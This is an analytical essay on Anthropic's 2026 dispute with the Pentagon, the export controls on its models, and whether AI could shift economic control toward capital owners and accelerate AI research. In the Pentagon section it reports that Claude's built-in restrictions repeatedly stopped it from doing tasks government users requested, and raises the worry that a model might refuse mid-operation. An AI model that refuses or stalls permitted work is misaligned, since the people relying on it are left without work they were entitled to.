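Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

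On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. The designation bars the military from using Claude and bars contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Officials more typically apply this label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

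The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic's control went beyond the contract, because it also builds restrictions into Claude. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court noted that these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation already under way. A commander who relies on a model has good reason to worry that it might refuse a task in the middle of an operation.

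Anthropic argued that the ban was arbitrary, not authorized by law, and unconstitutional. It challenged the ban in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal designations. In August, a federal judge in California found one of the designations unlawful. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation."

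The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also held that the President and the Secretary of War were responsible for weighing the competing risks.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when there is no evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, though the majority had found that it received both. The Pentagon declined to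 comment on the petition.

Other companies are worried about the precedent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about their own status. If refusing a contract term can be enough to make a supplier count as a risk, one that negotiates hard with the Pentagon risks losing much more than the contract.

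By November 20, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it reversed panels that had sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and a rehearing could still end in the same result.

So far, Anthropic has kept its terms and the Pentagon has kept its ban. The contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and the company's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the ban began. It might have grown faster without the ban, particularly among military contractors. But the Pentagon could tell its suppliers' staff to stop using Claude because the government regards it as a security risk. An ordinary customer, such as a bank, can stop buying from Anthropic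 if it dislikes the terms, but it doesn't have that power over its suppliers.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

In June, a different part of the government took control of who could use Anthropic's best models. Anthropic announced on June 12 that the government had imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict which technology may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called these controls "unprecedented".

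The controls also affected American customers. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government released Mythos to some US companies on June 26. The controls may have affected American companies because many of them employ foreign nationals, and American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

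The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after Anthropic's announcement. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department first reviewed national security concerns and that Anthropic had worked with the government. Anthropic then restored access. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the government never told the company why it had imposed the controls. Without a public explanation, other developers can't tell what would lead to the same treatment.

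The quick end to the controls is weak evidence that dependence on a model can change a government's decision, because the order of events fits several explanations. Anthropic might have had leverage. American companies wanted Mythos to protect their systems, and some probably complained to the government when they lost it, which would explain why the first partial release went to US companies. But the Commerce Department may instead have finished its review, or Anthropic may have made changes that satisfied it.

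For more than two weeks, the executive branch overrode Anthropic's decision about who could use its two strongest models. This is much better evidence of what a government can do than of developers' influence over governments. Anthropic can control access only if it is legally free to serve the customers it chooses.

### What Anthropic told investors

According to Mowshowitz's close reading, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about supply chain risk, lawsuits and new regulation, among many other things. These warnings show that the company regards government action as a possible threat to its business, but not how likely that action is. Companies list almost every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they omitted. The court record and the June controls are stronger evidence, because in both cases the government acted.

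Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down its development of more capable models unless the whole industry does. Only a government could require every developer in a country to slow down, so Anthropic has a reason to want the state to have that power, even while it fights the Pentagon. Its support for Public First is consistent with this.

Anthropic's size may bring it more attention from Congress. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei to warn that the share sale could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. Her party will control both chambers next year, so her concern could lead to tighter rules. The same risk could also give Anthropic influence without lobbying, because officials would hesitate to do anything that might ruin a company if many people's savings and hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts depended on it.

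## If AI replaces most workers, will its owners control the economy?

When Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon, people were still doing nearly all of the economy's work. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in $105 billion a year, less than 1% of what American employers spent on pay. If AI could do most of those jobs, much of that pay might go to the owners of machines instead. The amount would depend on how well machines can replace workers and on who owns the machines.

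### When more capital earns a bigger share

Economists split national income into wages and capital's share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and everything else that production needs besides labor. A standard formula for how the two combine is

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labor and $\alpha$ sets the weight of capital. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily capital replaces labor, as it did earlier for parameters and text. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, then

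$$\frac{\text{capital's income}}{\text{wages}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

More capital raises capital's share when $\sigma$ is above one, because the exponent is then positive, and lowers it when $\sigma$ is below one. The table shows an economy that starts with $100 of income and gains capital while the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity | Amount of capital | Total income | Owners' income | Wages | Capital's share |
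| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 1× | $100 | $40 | $60 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 10× | $156 | $10 | $146 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 100× | $166 | $1 | $164 | 1% |
| 1 | 10× | $251 | $100 | $151 | 40% |
| 2 | 10× | $348 | $236 | $112 | 68% |
| 2 | 100× | $2,116 | $1,840 | $276 | 87% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, owners with ten times as many machines earn a quarter of what they did before, because they have to compete for the few people who can run them. If it is 2, the same increase in machines cuts labor's share of income from 60% to 32%, but wages still nearly double.

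Wages never fall in this table because the only change is more of the same kind of capital. A new machine that takes over a whole job can lower wages. If software can do a bookkeeper's work for $5 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a bookkeeper more than that.

### The argument that capital will take nearly everything

The best-known version of the argument is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in late 2025 by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that, without redistribution, inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was below one, so capital such as hammers lost value once there weren't enough workers to use it. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from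 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital doesn't easily replace labor, at least in the United States. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labor, which suggests that labor was the scarcer input.

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to reverse this. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and every good and service has a machine-made version that buyers accept as a close substitute. Robots would then stay useful however many there were, and capital's share of income would rise toward 100%. They do not say when this will happen.

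After that, small differences in saving would compound. If two families start with equal wealth, and one's grows 10% a year while the other's grows 8%, the first ends up 6.3 times as rich as the second after a century. Today new founders keep displacing old fortunes, but under full automation, machines that somebody already owns would do the work of entrepreneurs. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to give underused workers better equipment.

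Money might also buy results more reliably than it does now. Google and Meta own far more compute than OpenAI and Anthropic, yet an analyst ranked the two smaller companies first in language models in May 2026. First-rate researchers are hard to identify, often care about more than pay, and can't be copied, whereas a company could run as many copies of an AI researcher as it had chips for. Talented people who start without money would then find it much harder to overtake those who start with it.

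AI might also change how governments treat their citizens. A state that depends on its workers for taxes and soldiers has a practical reason to keep them healthy and educated. If machines did both the work and the fighting, strikes would lose most of their force, and citizens would have to rely on elections or the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

### Would AI developers be the ones to collect?

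Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, addresses the essay's claims that labor's share will go to zero and that only a global progressive tax on capital can then prevent extreme inequality. The first claim requires machines to replace people in almost everything buyers want. If people remained necessary for some important services, spending would shift toward those services as everything else became cheap, and labor's share could rise. Trammell and Patel accept this but don't expect any such services to remain.

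Even if capital took nearly everything, AI developers might not get much of it. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the gains from railroads went to the people who traded goods by rail, not to the railroads' owners or engineers. Competition already limits AI developers' gains, since prices fall quickly and a rival usually matches a leading model within months.

However, competition removes only earnings above a normal return on capital. The table assumes perfect competition, and owners still receive 87% of income in its last row. Low prices help customers, but in a fully automated economy their money would have to come from property or the government.

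Owners of **land and materials** could receive some of the income that would otherwise go to machine owners. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income today. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and materials were 0.5, a tenfold increase in machines with no extra materials would raise that share to 34%, and a hundredfold increase would raise it to 84%. In the past, though, the share fell as economies grew, so people evidently found ways to overcome shortages. Trammell and Patel expect the share to stay low for a long time and then approach 100% once robots and solar panels fill the planet. A higher share would move income from machine owners to owners of land and materials, without giving workers any more of it.

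Ordinary people can own part of the machines by buying stock, but most own very little. In 2023, the wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of the public stock owned by households, and the bottom half held 1%. If all income went to shareholders in those proportions and averaged $100,000 a year per household, the top 1% would average $5.4 million and the bottom half $2,000. With those shares unchanged, the economy would have to grow 50-fold before the bottom half averaged $100,000. Poorer families' wealth is often mostly in a house, which isn't useful for running a robot factory.

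Ordinary investors also tend to buy in late. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 let the public buy its shares, but private investors had already valued the company at $965 billion in May. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

Governments could tax capital and share out the proceeds. In some ways this would be easier than taxing work, because people would no longer need high pay as a reason to work hard. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals for dividing the money and note that capital's share of income could rise a great deal even if many well-paid jobs remained.

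Capital is hard to tax because it can move to countries that tax it less. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into whichever taxes less. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much as the other after around a decade. If it earns 100% a year, as it might in a fast-growing automated economy, that takes less than a year. A tax on land and minerals avoids this problem but can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5% of income. Trammell and Patel conclude that governments would have to agree on a capital tax, and they doubt that this will be easy.

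Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One assumption here is that today's owners will keep their property. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* recalls that revolutionaries took the nobles' wealth by force, and suggests that owners could also lose wealth through due process if laws and financial arrangements became too complicated for them to follow. Many human owners could be in that position if AI advisers managed most investments and understood the rules far better than their clients.

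### Can AI research replace experiments?

A developer might gain control without first owning much of the world's capital, if the feedback loop between better models and faster research let it pull away from everyone else. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this loop with the equation

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

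$A$ is the quality of a developer's algorithms, and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves. $F$ combines research compute, $K$, with research labor, $L$, using the same kind of formula as before. The exponent $\phi$ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, $\lambda$ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once, and $\theta$ is a constant. Once AI can replace researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so $L$ grows with $A$.

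How much AI labor can increase research depends on whether extra labor can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose labor and compute start with equal weight, and AI multiplies research labor while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, a tenfold increase in labor raises the total research input 4.3-fold, and a hundredfold increase raises it about 30-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same increases raise it 1.8-fold and 1.98-fold, and no amount of labor can more than double it, because the AI researchers would not have enough compute to test their ideas.

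If the elasticity is above one, progress can accelerate without limit when $\phi + \lambda$ is greater than one. If the elasticity is below one, $\phi$ alone has to be greater than one. But if $\phi$ were greater than one, human researchers could have caused the same acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The researchers estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using how much research compute each company used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 20% more compute per employee, the elasticity is about 2. The estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and labor replace each other fairly easily.

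They then changed one assumption and supposed that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. In that case, what matters is how many such experiments the company can afford. A unit of computation became much cheaper during those years, but frontier models grew so quickly that each large experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

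The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked separate figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. In the second version they also hold training compute constant, so only the number of employees can vary in the ratio they are trying to explain. The estimate near zero therefore reflects how headcount, which includes sales and office staff, moved with relative prices. They advise caution about both results.

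Later work has added possible bottlenecks but has not measured this one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of human labor, data, and compute for experiments, training, and running AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labor can replace human labor in research, but deliberately leaves out possible shortages of compute for experiments.

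### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a developer is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

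METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of test scores. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' are.

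METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, the company didn't want confidential information to help its competitors move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the part most relevant to Whitfill and Wu's question.

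The estimate that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress implies that it has increased effective research labor by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR and didn't see the unredacted report, does the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress also comes from more training compute, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, with an elasticity of one, labor has to increase by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates that it has to increase about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

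Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming a line of code is still worth as much as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and AI may simply write longer programs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit for that acceleration. In his view, if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to give them more compute for experiments, and this compute causes part of the acceleration. He models progress as proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. If both increase fourfold, so does progress, but a fourfold increase in labor alone would only slightly more than double it. He estimates that AI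 accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

Growth in R&D compute could explain faster progress only if that growth had sped up, and Anthropic's published spending doesn't clearly show that it did. Spending on R&D compute rose from $4.1 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of about $12 billion in the first half of 2026, which is close to the fourfold yearly growth in the company's total compute spending. But spending is only a rough measure of computation when chip prices are changing, so Tadepalli could still be right.

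If he is wrong, the elasticity is probably not very low. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, extra labor could at most double research input, which would hardly be enough for the two- to threefold improvement that Cotra needs.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference.

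In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

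Anthropic said in an amended prospectus on November 10 that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The statement is mainly a forecast, so it adds little to METR's measurement of what has already happened.

Anthropic's faster progress also doesn't mean it is pulling ahead of its rivals. Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader. If only the leader doubles its pace for a year, the follower ends the year 16 months behind, measured at its own pace. If both double their pace, the lag shrinks to two months. OpenAI's pretraining progress also sped up in 2026, and the best open-weight models were still only months behind the best released closed models.

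If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, much of the gain from automated research could go to chip owners. Every developer would have more good ideas than it could test, and would bid up the price of the compute needed to test them.

### What the labor share shows so far

*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. If the argument for capital is right, labor's share should fall, as it has, but the change is small and could have other causes.

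Labor's share falls when pay per hour grows more slowly than output per hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, labor's share would drop from 50.0% to 49.6% in a year if pay per hour, adjusted for the same price changes, rose 1.3%. A weak job market or companies raising prices faster than wages could produce that gap.

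The 2.1% productivity figure is also hard to reconcile with machines replacing workers on a large scale, because the remaining workers should then be producing much more per hour. The figure is at the low end of its range over the past two years. AI may have raised it a little, or other changes may be hiding a larger effect.

Faster economic growth isn't good evidence that AI is replacing workers either. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Axios (2026) partly credits business investment in AI for the upward revision to that figure. Building a data center adds to national output in the quarter the work is done, whether or not its chips ever replace anyone.

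The same spending raises the profits of chip makers. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, annualized, is about $260 billion, or roughly 0.8% of US gross domestic income. Half that amount would be enough to move labor's share from 50.0% to 49.6%. Some of Nvidia's profit may be counted in other countries' national accounts, but the comparison shows that a chip shortage could noticeably lower labor's share before AI had taken many jobs.

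Gross income also includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with 5% to 10% for capital in general. As companies buy more chips, more of the income that doesn't go to workers has to pay for replacements, so the owners' net gain is smaller than the fall in labor's share. Capital's share was already rising before 2026 and reached as much as 44% in American nonfarm business, by a somewhat different measure. Nobody has separated AI's part in the latest change from whatever was already raising capital's share.
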